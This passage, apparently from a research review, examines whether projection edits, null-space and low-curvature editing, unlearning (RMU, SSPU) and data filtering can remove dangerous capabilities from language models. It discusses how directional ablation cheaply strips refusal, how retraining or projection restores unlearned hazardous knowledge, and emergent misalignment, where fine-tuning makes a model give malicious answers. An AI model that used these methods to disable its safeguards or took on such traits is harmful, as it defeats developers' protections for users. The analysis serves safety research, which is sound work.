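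The theorem concerns one activation vector and one label, so it applies even less directly to generated text. A written procedure takes hundreds of tokens, and each one becomes input for those that follow. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later, even if an eraser has removed that result from the activations where the model first computed it.

It is also unclear how to label the training texts. A developer could mark each one as dangerous virology or not, but that label describes the topic rather than the capability. Even if a linear classifier could no longer detect the topic from a model's activations, the model might still predict the next step of a protocol correctly.

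### How much harmless variation does a deletion remove?

One simple measure of collateral damage is the share of harmless variance inside the deleted subspace:

share = tr(VᵀΣV) / tr(Σ)

Σ is the covariance of activations on harmless text, V spans the deleted subspace as before, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the variance inside the subspace, and the denominator is the total variance. The ratio is also the average squared distance that the projection moves a harmless activation, after the mean is subtracted from the activations, divided by the total variance.

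Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a refusal direction holds 0.5% of the total variance in harmless activations, and a ten-dimensional subspace linked to some technical field holds 30%. A random ten-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream would hold about 0.2% on average. The technical subspace's share would be much larger because it was built from directions that are heavily used in harmless text.

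A direction's variance is only a proxy for its usefulness. Later layers might not use a direction that varies a lot, and one that varies little might control an important decision. For example, the refusal component is small, but deleting it changes whether the model helps.

The closest published measure is the energy-kept ratio in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). It is the share of a weight update's squared size that lies in a chosen subspace. The paper compares random directions with the directions in which safety or general alignment training had changed a model most. Both kept the same share of later fine-tuning updates, but the parts along the alignment directions generally affected behaviour more. The differences were sometimes small. When three quarters of the directions were kept in Llama 3.2 1B, harmful fine-tuning produced a harm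 score of 3.66 out of 5 with the alignment directions, against 3.55 and 3.56 with two random controls. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the random controls scored slightly higher than the alignment directions.

The number of dimensions is no better a guide. *LEACE* reports removing part-of-speech information from every layer of Llama and Pythia models, and separately removing random subspaces of equal dimension for comparison. The scores below are prediction losses in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

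| Model | Original | Random subspace deleted | Part of speech deleted | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| Llama 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Deleting a few random dimensions from Pythia 12B had almost no effect, but deleting the same number linked to grammar made it worse at predicting text than simple frequency counts. To find out what else a deletion damages, a developer has to test the edited model on harmless tasks, including ones close to the deleted material.

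### One decision against many skills

Refusal is a yes-or-no decision that a small signal can switch, because the model already has everything it needs to answer or decline.

Refusing is a decision, but writing a correct technical procedure requires the model to recall facts, put steps in order, keep quantities consistent, notice when one choice rules out another, and explain the result clearly. It uses most of these skills for harmless chemistry or programming too. A deletion that removes the shared skills also makes the model worse at the harmless work, but if those skills remain, the model may be able to work out much of what the deletion removed.

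Removing a capability also has to work more reliably than removing refusal. An attacker who removes refusal can tolerate some refusals, but a developer who removes a capability needs the model to fail at the task however someone words the request, even if they break it into harmless-looking questions or supply some of the missing information themselves.

Ponkshe and colleagues provide some indirect support for this entanglement argument. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting weight update by projecting out the main alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but lowered accuracy less. The experiment doesn't directly test removal of a technical capability, because it tried to remove a willingness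 to give harmful answers, and only from the weight changes made in one round of fine-tuning.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. A refusal direction can still exist, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and have different averages, and directional ablation uses only the averages.

Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the argument. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erased attributes such as gender, aiming to stop even non-linear classifiers from detecting them. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce the statistical dependence between the activations and the unwanted attribute, while keeping information useful for another task, such as predicting someone's profession. Erasure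 still removed some of that useful information, but less of it in activations from more capable models, which kept different kinds of information more separate. If this extends to technical knowledge, removal could become easier as models improve. That is very uncertain, because an ability to plan experiments is not a label like a person's gender.

It may still be possible to remove a capability cleanly when it shares most of its components with harmless work. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on ten pieces of knowledge, nine of them common in harmless work and one an obscure fact with no other use. A developer could delete the obscure fact and spare the rest, but this would work only if the model could not infer the missing fact and the user could not find it elsewhere. Some facts may be fairly localized in the weights. Several editing methods assume that MLP layers store facts, and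 they change the weights linked to a particular subject. Research on confined updates gives some idea of how well a developer can change individual facts without damaging the rest of the model.

### Null-space and low-curvature editing

Suppose an MLP weight matrix W receives inputs k₁, k₂ and so on when the model reads harmless text. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔW·k = 0 for each of these inputs, the layer's output on that text does not change. Null-space editing, which the AlphaEdit method uses, allows only such updates.

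With enough varied harmless text, the inputs span nearly every dimension and leave almost no room for an update that doesn't affect them. In practice, the developer ignores directions in which the inputs have only small components, which makes room for an update but weakens the protection of the model's behavior on harmless text.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, protect the model's performance instead of its internal activations. Their method looks for changes to the weights that barely affect the loss on a sample of ordinary text, even if some activations move. For a small change Δ to the weights, the effect on this loss is roughly

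½ ΔᵀGΔ

where G is a curvature matrix, which records how sharply the loss bends in each direction. This formula normally assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Language models seldom reach one, so Ikram and colleagues use a measure of change called the Bregman divergence, which subtracts the slope and leaves the curvature.

CrispEdit then works as follows:

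1. Estimate G on the sample of ordinary text.
2. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions with a separate curvature for each.
3. Mark the most curved directions until they account for a chosen share γ of the total curvature.
4. Fine-tune on the new facts, but remove the marked directions from the gradient before every step.

If three directions have curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, a step of 0.1 along each would raise the ordinary loss by 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 respectively. With γ = 0.99, CrispEdit removes the first two directions from the edit, because the first accounts for only about 91% of the total curvature. An editing gradient of (3, 2, 1) therefore becomes (0, 0, 1). The remaining step barely raises the ordinary loss, but it keeps only a fourteenth of the gradient's squared length.

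G is too large to store for a real model. One MLP output matrix in Llama-3 8B has about 59 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have over 10¹⁵ entries. CrispEdit approximates it with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, which together have about 220 million entries.

Ikram and colleagues proved that, within a single layer, every update in AlphaEdit's exact null space also lies in the zero-curvature space of G, because an update that leaves the layer's outputs unchanged cannot change the loss. The reverse doesn't hold, since a change in the outputs may have no effect on later layers, so low-curvature editing allows more updates.

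They tested this by changing 3,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives percentages for one of their three datasets. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer, with and without extra text that framed the prompt as a question to answer.

| Method | New answer, with framing | New answer, without | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
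| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit preserved general ability well and could estimate the curvature from 100 samples of ordinary text. AlphaEdit damaged the model despite its stricter theory. Ikram and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit's edits worked only after its null space was relaxed so far that it no longer protected much.

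This is good evidence that a developer can change thousands of individual answers with little collateral damage, but weaker evidence about removal. Without the framing, CrispEdit's new answer appeared 57.4% of the time on this dataset and only 28.4% on another. Even when the new answer appears, the old fact may remain in the weights, and the test did not measure whether it does.

To use CrispEdit on a dangerous capability, a developer would also have to choose which ordinary text to protect. If that text includes plenty of harmless virology, the projection will block changes to skills that harmless and dangerous virology share, so the edit may do too little, like the shortened gradient in the example. If the developer leaves harmless virology out, the edit can go further, but nothing specifically protects that knowledge. How well this would work depends on how much of the capability lies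 in directions that harmless work hardly uses. Ikram and colleagues have not measured this, and they mention editing out harmful generation only as a possible future use.

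## Has any projection edit removed a capability without damaging the model?

In the introduction to *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich reports finding no projection-style edit in the literature that removes a chosen generative capability without destroying the model. If he is right, no known projection can remove dangerous knowledge and leave the model working, although projection can remove refusal with little compute.

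The claim is hard to check from the paper alone. Its survey of earlier work covers refusal hardening, unlearning, data filtering, tamper resistance and the editing of individual facts, but the survey includes no projection edit aimed at a capability, and the paper doesn't describe how he searched. The claim also helps to justify his method, which leaves the knowledge in the model. One published counterexample would refute the claim, and several papers look like candidates.

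### Four conditions for a clean removal

A projection edit would have to meet four conditions to count as a clean removal:

1. **Generation:** the edited model can't produce correct, usable content of the targeted kind.
2. **Related abilities:** it can still do harmless work in the same field, such as defending a network after an edit aimed at attacks on networks.
3. **General abilities:** it can still reason, calculate and write fluently.
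4. **Persistence:** the loss remains when someone rewords the request, supplies part of the answer or briefly retrains the model.

An edit has to meet all four conditions at once, because meeting only some of them can be trivial. Adding heavy noise to every weight would stop the model from generating the content, and leaving the weights unchanged would preserve everything else.

Testing generation requires an expert in the field to read the model's output with refusals disabled, because a refusal gives no evidence of what knowledge the model has. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model can write. They can also understate its knowledge, since a damaged model may fail to pick the right letter while its weights still hold the answer.

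Damage to related abilities is easy to miss because general tests average over many fields. MMLU, for example, has 57 subjects. If all counted equally and an edit lowered one from 68% to 25%, the level of random guessing, the overall score would fall by 43/57, or about 0.75 points. Most papers would describe a change that small as no damage.

Brief retraining helps show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. If training on a few facts also restores others that weren't in the training examples, the weights probably still contained them.

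Russinovich's wording is less strict, since it requires only that the edit not destroy the model. An edit that removed a model's attack skills along with half of its network-defence skills would refute his claim but still fail the second condition.

### Edits that target toxic language

Most projection edits meant to make a model safer target toxic language, such as insults and slurs. An early example is ProFS (2024), which Si, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* as editing a model's parameters away from a toxic subspace. Their overview of 27 methods lists tests of ProFS on one safety dataset and seven datasets for general usefulness, all with models below about 12 billion parameters, and no test against adversarial attacks. They also retested eight of the methods and found that those acting on a model's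 activations or parameters often made it less useful.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents GLOSS, which addresses a weakness in some earlier edits for reducing toxicity. Those edits delete individual "toxic vectors", the output vectors of MLP neurons that promote toxic words. Duan and colleagues found that combinations of the remaining, non-toxic vectors can rebuild a deleted one.

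A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose one neuron writes the toxic vector (1, 1), and two harmless neurons write (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a developer deletes only the toxic neuron, the other two still produce (1, 1) when both are active. GLOSS instead identifies a toxic subspace shared across the whole model and removes it from the MLP weights. In the example, projecting (1, 1) out of every neuron turns the harmless vectors into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which cancel when both neurons are active. But each harmless vector loses half its squared length, so the edit also changes whatever else those neurons did.

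Duan and colleagues report better detoxification than earlier methods, with general abilities preserved, on models including Qwen3. But a toxicity score measures how often a model writes abusive text, not whether it can. A model that no longer answers rude prompts rudely may still be able to write all the same insults in a film script. Toxic language also depends on word choice and tone, so it is closer to a style than to a skill like writing a working exploit. Success here would be encouraging for projection in general, but it wouldn't give Russinovich a counterexample, because it wouldn't show that a capability had been removed.

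Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, give more detail about the costs. Their method, TRNE, changes a weight matrix W by a rank-one update, which means that the change is built from just two vectors:

W′ = W − α · δμᵀ / ‖μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation that enters the matrix on toxic prompts, δ is the difference between that average and the one for neutral prompts, and α is the strength of the edit. For an input x, the edit subtracts α · (μ·x / ‖μ‖²) · δ from the output. A projection subtracts exactly what a matrix writes along a direction, which leaves zero along that direction. TRNE subtracts an amount that depends on α, regardless of how much the matrix writes there, so a strong edit can push the output far in the opposite direction.

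Beniwal and Singh expect neutral text to pass through unchanged because its activations should be perpendicular to μ, the average toxic activation. This seems unlikely, since toxic and neutral text have a lot in common. If the toxic average were (10, 2) and the neutral average (10, 0), then μ·x / ‖μ‖² for the neutral average would be 100/104, so neutral text would receive about 96% of the correction meant for toxic text. That may be one reason strong edits ruin the model.

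They tested five small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and used two classifiers, PolyGuard and Llama Guard, to label the replies. The table shows the settings they chose as examples, all of which edit MLP layers. The two middle columns give the percentage of replies that each classifier labelled unsafe. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Layers edited, strength | PolyGuard | Llama Guard | Perplexity |
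|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5, 2 | 28.2 → 24.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5, 5 | 37.8 → 32.2 | 2.2 → 1.0 | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10, 2 | 44.6 → 29.8 | 4.4 → 3.0 | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10, 5 | 44.8 → 38.2 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 10, 20 | 39.8 → 0.0 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 22.2 → 9,297 |

Most of the flagged replies remained after the mild edits. The only edit in the table that brought both rates to zero left the model unable to write, and Beniwal and Singh acknowledge that its perfect score reflects incoherent text. An equally strong edit caused the same kind of collapse on Gemma, raising perplexity to 1,745, but there PolyGuard's unsafe rate went up by 21 points.

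The two classifiers also disagreed by 25 to 40 points before any edit. Beniwal and Singh attribute this partly to PolyGuard marking refusals and evasions as problems, which means its score doesn't measure toxicity alone. They measured general ability only by perplexity, which wouldn't reveal the loss of a particular skill.

### A projection for hazardous cyber knowledge

SSPU comes much closer to the kind of edit Russinovich had in mind, because it targets technical knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to make models forget material about cyberattacks in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. SSPU removes the knowledge through gradient descent, with the updates confined to a subspace.

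SSPU chooses its subspaces with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own vector in the residual stream. The method works as follows:

1. Measure how strongly each feature responds to text about cyberattacks and to Wikipedia articles.
2. Collect the vectors of features that respond strongly to the cyberattack text and relatively weakly to Wikipedia. They span the "relevant" subspace, with a basis U.
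3. Collect the vectors of the features that respond least to the cyberattack text. They span the "irrelevant" subspace. Pick a random target vector c inside it.
4. Train the first three layers so that activations on cyberattack text move to c and activations on Wikipedia text stay where they were. Penalise any part of the weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace.

The training loss is

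L = ‖h_cyber − c‖² + a · ‖h_wiki − h₀‖² + λ · ‖(I − UUᵀ)(W − W₀)‖²

where h₀ and W₀ are the original activations and weights, and a and λ are chosen weightings. The projection appears only in the last term, and only as a penalty, so it discourages changes outside the subspace without ruling them out.

Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to every relevant direction, but they compute the two bases separately, which doesn't guarantee that they are orthogonal. The relevant subspace is also large. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 1,024 features in a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, so it may cover up to 44% of the dimensions.

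They measured forgetting with the cyber section of WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after the edit.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.6 → 23.9 | 56.8 → 55.6 | 49.2 → 48.5 | 43.8 → 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.0 → 26.1 | 68.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 63.4 | 77.3 → 23.4 |

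Both models fell to the level of random guessing on the cyber questions. Gemma's other scores dropped by less than two points each, the best result for any of these edits. But Gemma started only about 13 points above guessing, so there was little of this knowledge to remove. Llama had more, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by 54 points, a loss of more than two thirds. Llama therefore fails the third condition, even though its TruthfulQA score rose slightly.

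Wang and colleagues also varied λ, the strength of the projection penalty. These are the results for Llama with a subspace built from 100 features.

| Penalty λ | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| 0.01 | 41.4 | 65.4 |
| 0.001 | 29.3 | 63.6 |
| 0.0001 | 23.9 | 47.2 |
| 0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

The model lost its cyber knowledge and everything else MMLU measures when there was no penalty, and kept most of both under the strongest penalty. The projection protects the model, as intended, but it also protects the knowledge the developer wants to remove. No setting in the table brought the cyber score near 25% while keeping MMLU near its original value. The trade-off hardly appeared on Gemma, where the cyber score was about 25% and MMLU between 54.8% and 55.8% at every setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more careful tuning. That may be true,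 but another explanation is that the trade-off appears only when the model has a lot of knowledge to remove.

When each cyber question was reworded in four ways, the edited Gemma still answered no more than 25% correctly. With a rival method that suppresses autoencoder features while the model runs, accuracy recovered to between 33% and 42%. This is evidence that the edit doesn't depend on exact wording, but it doesn't show whether the edit would survive retraining.

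Retraining could plausibly restore the capability, because SSPU changes only the first three of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. It trains those layers to replace activations on cyberattack text with an unrelated vector, so the later layers don't receive a usable version of the question. Any cyber knowledge stored in the later layers is still in the released weights. The low test score may therefore mean that the model can no longer make sense of the question. No one has tested whether the edited model can still write an exploit, so SSPU has only been shown to lower a test score.

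The edit could also have damaged harmless security knowledge without anyone noticing. The training protected only Wikipedia articles on general subjects, and Wang and colleagues report no separate test of defensive security work. They acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that unrelated abilities survive.

### Forgetting inside a null space

Null-space constrained unlearning, such as NSRU (2026), makes the protection stricter by requiring the update ΔW to leave a layer's output unchanged on a sample of harmless inputs, as in null-space editing of facts.

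A harmful input k is the sum of a shared part, which lies in the span of the harmless inputs, and a perpendicular part, k_new. The update has no effect on the shared part, so ΔW·k = ΔW·k_new. If the shared part accounts for 90% of the squared length of k, k_new is √0.1, or about 0.32, times as long as k. The update then has to be about three times as large as an unconstrained one to change the layer's output by the same amount. A larger update also has a stronger effect on any harmless input that the sample missed.

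A method like this can do very well on harmless tests that resemble its sample, because the constraint guarantees that a layer's output on the sample stays the same. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless work that the sample left out, and it doesn't show whether the harmful capability is gone. Only tests of what the model can write, before and after some retraining, could show whether the capability was removed.

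### Looking for a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues' attempt to project out harmful fine-tuning reduced usefulness along with harmfulness. They also tested whether safety has its own subspace in the weights by fine-tuning models on mathematics, harmful answers, and examples of safe behaviour. If it did, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should change many of the same directions, because harmful fine-tuning removes the behaviour that safety training adds.

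To compare two weight changes, they found the main directions of each and computed

overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are the k_A and k_B main directions of the two changes. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces with 50 and 100 dimensions in a 5,120-dimensional space would score about 0.02.

Of the three pairs of updates, the harmful and safety pair never had the highest overlap and sometimes had the lowest. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that projection-based defences are unlikely to suppress harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness.

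That conclusion is well supported for the dominant directions of a weight update in models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, but it is too broad for all projections. Directional ablation is also a projection, and it separates refusal from most other abilities quite cleanly. The difference is in how each method finds its directions. The dominant directions of a weight update are those where training changed the weights most, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be specific to safety. A more selective search might do better, for safety or for a capability.

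### When a deleted signal comes back

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a more selective search and still failed to remove a trait from a finished model. The trait comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, differences in the activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf calls the main directions of those differences a persona subspace. The subspaces were similar across four unrelated subject areas. Adding the persona signal to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to as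 much as 45.4%.

Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented the trait from forming. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. The model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, and its score on that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removed a misaligned trait or the model's ability to portray a bad character at all. A model that helps novelists needs that ability, so it is unclear whether the edit meets the second condition.

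Prevention during training is of limited use if a model has already learned something dangerous. Nadaf therefore tried three edits to the weights after training, and none worked.

The first test was an attempt to delete the standing trait without deleting the ability to portray a bad author. The portrayal ability fell by more than the trait did, although this was the least conclusive of the three tests. In the second, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight change caused by fine-tuning. That component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment, because fine-tuning had installed the trait mostly through weight changes in other directions.

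The third edit projected the persona directions out of matrices that write to the residual stream, much as directional ablation does for refusal. Nadaf then re-extracted the persona subspace from the edited model, and about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had projected out.

This result is possible because the residual stream is a running sum. To keep a signal out of a direction, a projection has to cover everything that adds to the stream, including earlier layers and the vectors that represent the input tokens. Anything the edit leaves out can write the signal back. The 97% describes where the new subspace points, not how strong the signal is, so a much weaker signal in the same directions would produce the same figure.

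Nadaf also added the persona signal directly to the activations and measured how much was needed to bring back the trait. The edited model began to respond at the same amount of added signal as the unedited one, and its response then rose slightly faster. This is fairly good evidence that the trait is still available, but it's also roughly what one would expect, because the edit changes what layers write to the activations and not how later layers respond to them. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent would be a model that no longer retrieves a fact by itself but uses it competently once the user supplies it.

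Deleting the subspace from a fine-tuned model's activations at inference removed 36% of the misalignment. So the signal accounts for part of the trait's expression, and the rest may arise in other ways. Nadaf also cites two attempts by other groups to penalise such directions during training, in which the model came to use other directions or the trait returned in a second pass through the data.

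These results all come from one model, and the three failed edits share one way of choosing directions in the weights. Nadaf found another set of directions where fine-tuning had concentrated its changes but didn't try deleting those after training. The experiment also concerns a disposition, which may behave differently from technical knowledge. Its main lesson for capability removal is that a test score taken straight after an edit might not reveal that the model can refill the subspace the projection cleared.

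### Closing components instead of deleting directions

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Latents to Wires*, work with parts of the network instead of directions. Their method, L2W, "closes" a component, such as an attention head or a single MLP neuron, by setting its output to zero. This removes everything the component writes, in every direction, but other components can still write the same thing. L2W therefore repeats the search until the target stops appearing:

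1. Someone describes the target in words, and the model answers a set of prompts that tend to bring it out.
2. A judge model flags the answers that still contain the target, and an analyst model marks the words that establish it.
3. L2W scores components by how strongly they pushed the model towards those words, and closes the ones that help without making matters worse.
4. When no flagged answers remain, L2W reopens as many components as it can without bringing the target back, to recover lost abilities.

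One target was the model's claim about its own identity. After the first round of closures, a Qwen model stopped calling itself Qwen but mentioned its developer, Alibaba, instead. A second round removed that answer too. The first round would have looked successful if the answers had been searched only for the word "Qwen".

Jin and colleagues removed such self-descriptions in all nine runs, across three configurations of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and found no trace of them in held-out tests. The search does not use these tests, which check both whether the target is gone and whether the model can still do related work. Jin and colleagues say that most but not all removals left the model's abilities intact. None of the projection edits comes with a test of related abilities designed this way.

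The targets are much simpler than a dangerous skill. A model's name is a memorised fact of a few words, and forgetting it doesn't interfere with any reasoning. Jin and colleagues mention dangerous capabilities as a possible use, but their experiments on language models didn't try to remove one. The closest they came was stopping an image generator from rendering nudity. Producing such an image is a generative capability, but they edited the text encoder, which turns the user's words into input for the part that draws the picture. That part didn't change, so the system may have lost the ability to understand the request while keeping the ability to fulfil it. SSPU raises the same doubt about cyber knowledge.

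### What the candidates leave open

The table sets the candidates against the four conditions. "Open" means that the evidence described above doesn't settle the matter.

| Edit and target | Can't generate it | Related abilities kept | General abilities kept | Loss persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS, toxic language | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| GLOSS, toxic language | Open | Open | Yes, as reported | Open |
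| TRNE, toxic language | No | Open | Only with mild edits | Open |
| SSPU on Gemma 2 2B, cyber knowledge | Open | Open | Yes | After rewording |
| SSPU on Llama-3.1 8B, cyber knowledge | Open | Open | No | Open |
| Persona projection after training | No | Open | Open | No |
| L2W (not a projection), self-descriptions | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | On new prompts |

No projection edit in the table meets all four conditions, and none has been shown to stop a model from generating the targeted content while keeping the model usable. These candidates therefore give no reason to reject Russinovich's claim. A developer who relied on a projection edit to release a model today would have only a multiple-choice score or a toxicity classifier as evidence that the edit worked.

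But the table is weak evidence that clean removal is impossible, because it has far more "open" entries than failures. For instance, nobody has shown that SSPU leaves Gemma able to write exploits. The failures also have specific causes that someone might fix, such as a subspace chosen from the largest weight changes, or an edit that missed some of the layers that write to the residual stream.

The entanglement argument doesn't prove that projection can't remove a capability without damaging the model, because it doesn't cover every way of choosing a subspace. Llama's mathematics score under SSPU fits the argument, but L2W's success with self-descriptions suggests that some narrow memories can be removed without much damage. None of these experiments was designed to test whether any dangerous capability depends on such a memory.

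## Do unlearning and data filtering remove what projection leaves?

Besides projection, developers have two main ways to try to remove a capability rather than train the model to refuse. Unlearning trains a finished model until it no longer shows some chosen knowledge. Data filtering leaves the relevant texts out of pretraining. The common unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge that a little retraining brings back, although a few from 2025 and 2026 do considerably better. Filtering has held up best, but the main evidence covers one narrow subject and fairly weak models.

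### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is one of the most widely used unlearning methods. It needs a forget set, which is text on the hazardous subject, and a retain set of ordinary text. In the form given in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), it minimises

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h is the activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and u is a random vector of length one. The constant c sets the length of the target, and β sets how much the ordinary text counts. Training goes as follows:

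1. Choose a layer, draw u at random and keep it fixed.
2. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far the activations at that layer are from c·u.
3. Run ordinary text through both copies and measure how far the activations have drifted from the original ones.
4. Adjust the weights of a few layers, none of them later than the chosen one, to reduce both distances. Then repeat with new text.

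This is nearly the same loss as SSPU's, without the penalty that keeps SSPU's weight changes inside a subspace.

Suppose two hazardous facts produce the activations (5, 1) and (1, 4), and successful training moves both to the target, (6, 8). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the later layers then receive the same input for both facts, so the model has to answer questions about them the same way. As with SSPU, any knowledge in those later layers stays in the weights.

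*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP questions, and later papers also credit it with introducing RMU. One version of the paper describes a similar method, CUT, which pushes activations in a direction meant to represent a novice, whereas RMU uses a random direction. On Zephyr 7B, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on its virology and computer security questions dropped sharply.

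Li and colleagues also looked for leftover knowledge. Linear classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did little better than guessing, and more than seven hours of automated prompt search on a larger model produced only gibberish. The team took this as evidence that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge. However, the classifiers tested only the activations, and a model's weights can still contain facts that its activations don't reveal.

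### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a stricter definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has truly removed that date, the unlearned weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. In symbols,

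I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in guessing the other.

Nobody can directly check whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, since that would mean training models on alternative histories. A practical substitute uses facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The tester makes the model unlearn all of them, retrains it on four fifths, and then asks about the remaining fifth. Retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, because they don't follow from the others. If the model can now recall them, they were still in the weights, and retraining undid whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

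Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, one that makes the forget set less probable while preserving performance on the retain set and one that trains the model on wrong answers. Every method that left other abilities largely intact failed to remove knowledge from pretraining. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio makes the methods look slightly worse than they were, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original scored 65%, a recovery of 88% would mean about 57%, which is still most of the knowledge, or 32 of the 40 points above guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. The forgotten facts remained recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on the retain questions down to 25%.

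Two further experiments make the test more convincing. The first used invented names and birth years. After retraining on some of them, a model that had never seen any scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the facts were close to independent. The second used a model known to retain facts it had been trained to suppress. Training only the first half of its layers taught it the birth years, and training only the second half then suppressed some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

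A model can pass the test without having lost the knowledge. For example, unlearning might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that uncovering some doesn't uncover others. The test also can't measure skills. Practice on some programming problems improves performance on others even in a model that started with no programming knowledge, so a tester can't tell whether a model is recovering a skill or learning it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) suggests that removing facts could remove many skills too, since a model can't write Python without knowing its syntax. That is a reasonable hope, but it doesn't provide a test for generative capability.

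Attackers may not need hazardous text to undo unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 3B and found that further training on harmless instructions restored forgotten knowledge in most of the models. Projection can also restore knowledge, without any training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a case where deleting residual-stream directions brought an unlearned model's biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

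### What newer unlearning methods score

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why the knowledge returns so easily. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations on hazardous text, and many examples share them. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions. Retraining on a few examples reverses the change for all the others. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction with variance σ² is roughly

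1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. If kT = 0.03, a direction with variance 100 recovers 95% of the way, and one with variance 1 recovers only 3%.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) projects the dominant directions out of the activations before it computes the unlearning loss. This steers training towards the minor directions, where changes last longer, but the projection itself doesn't delete anything from the model.

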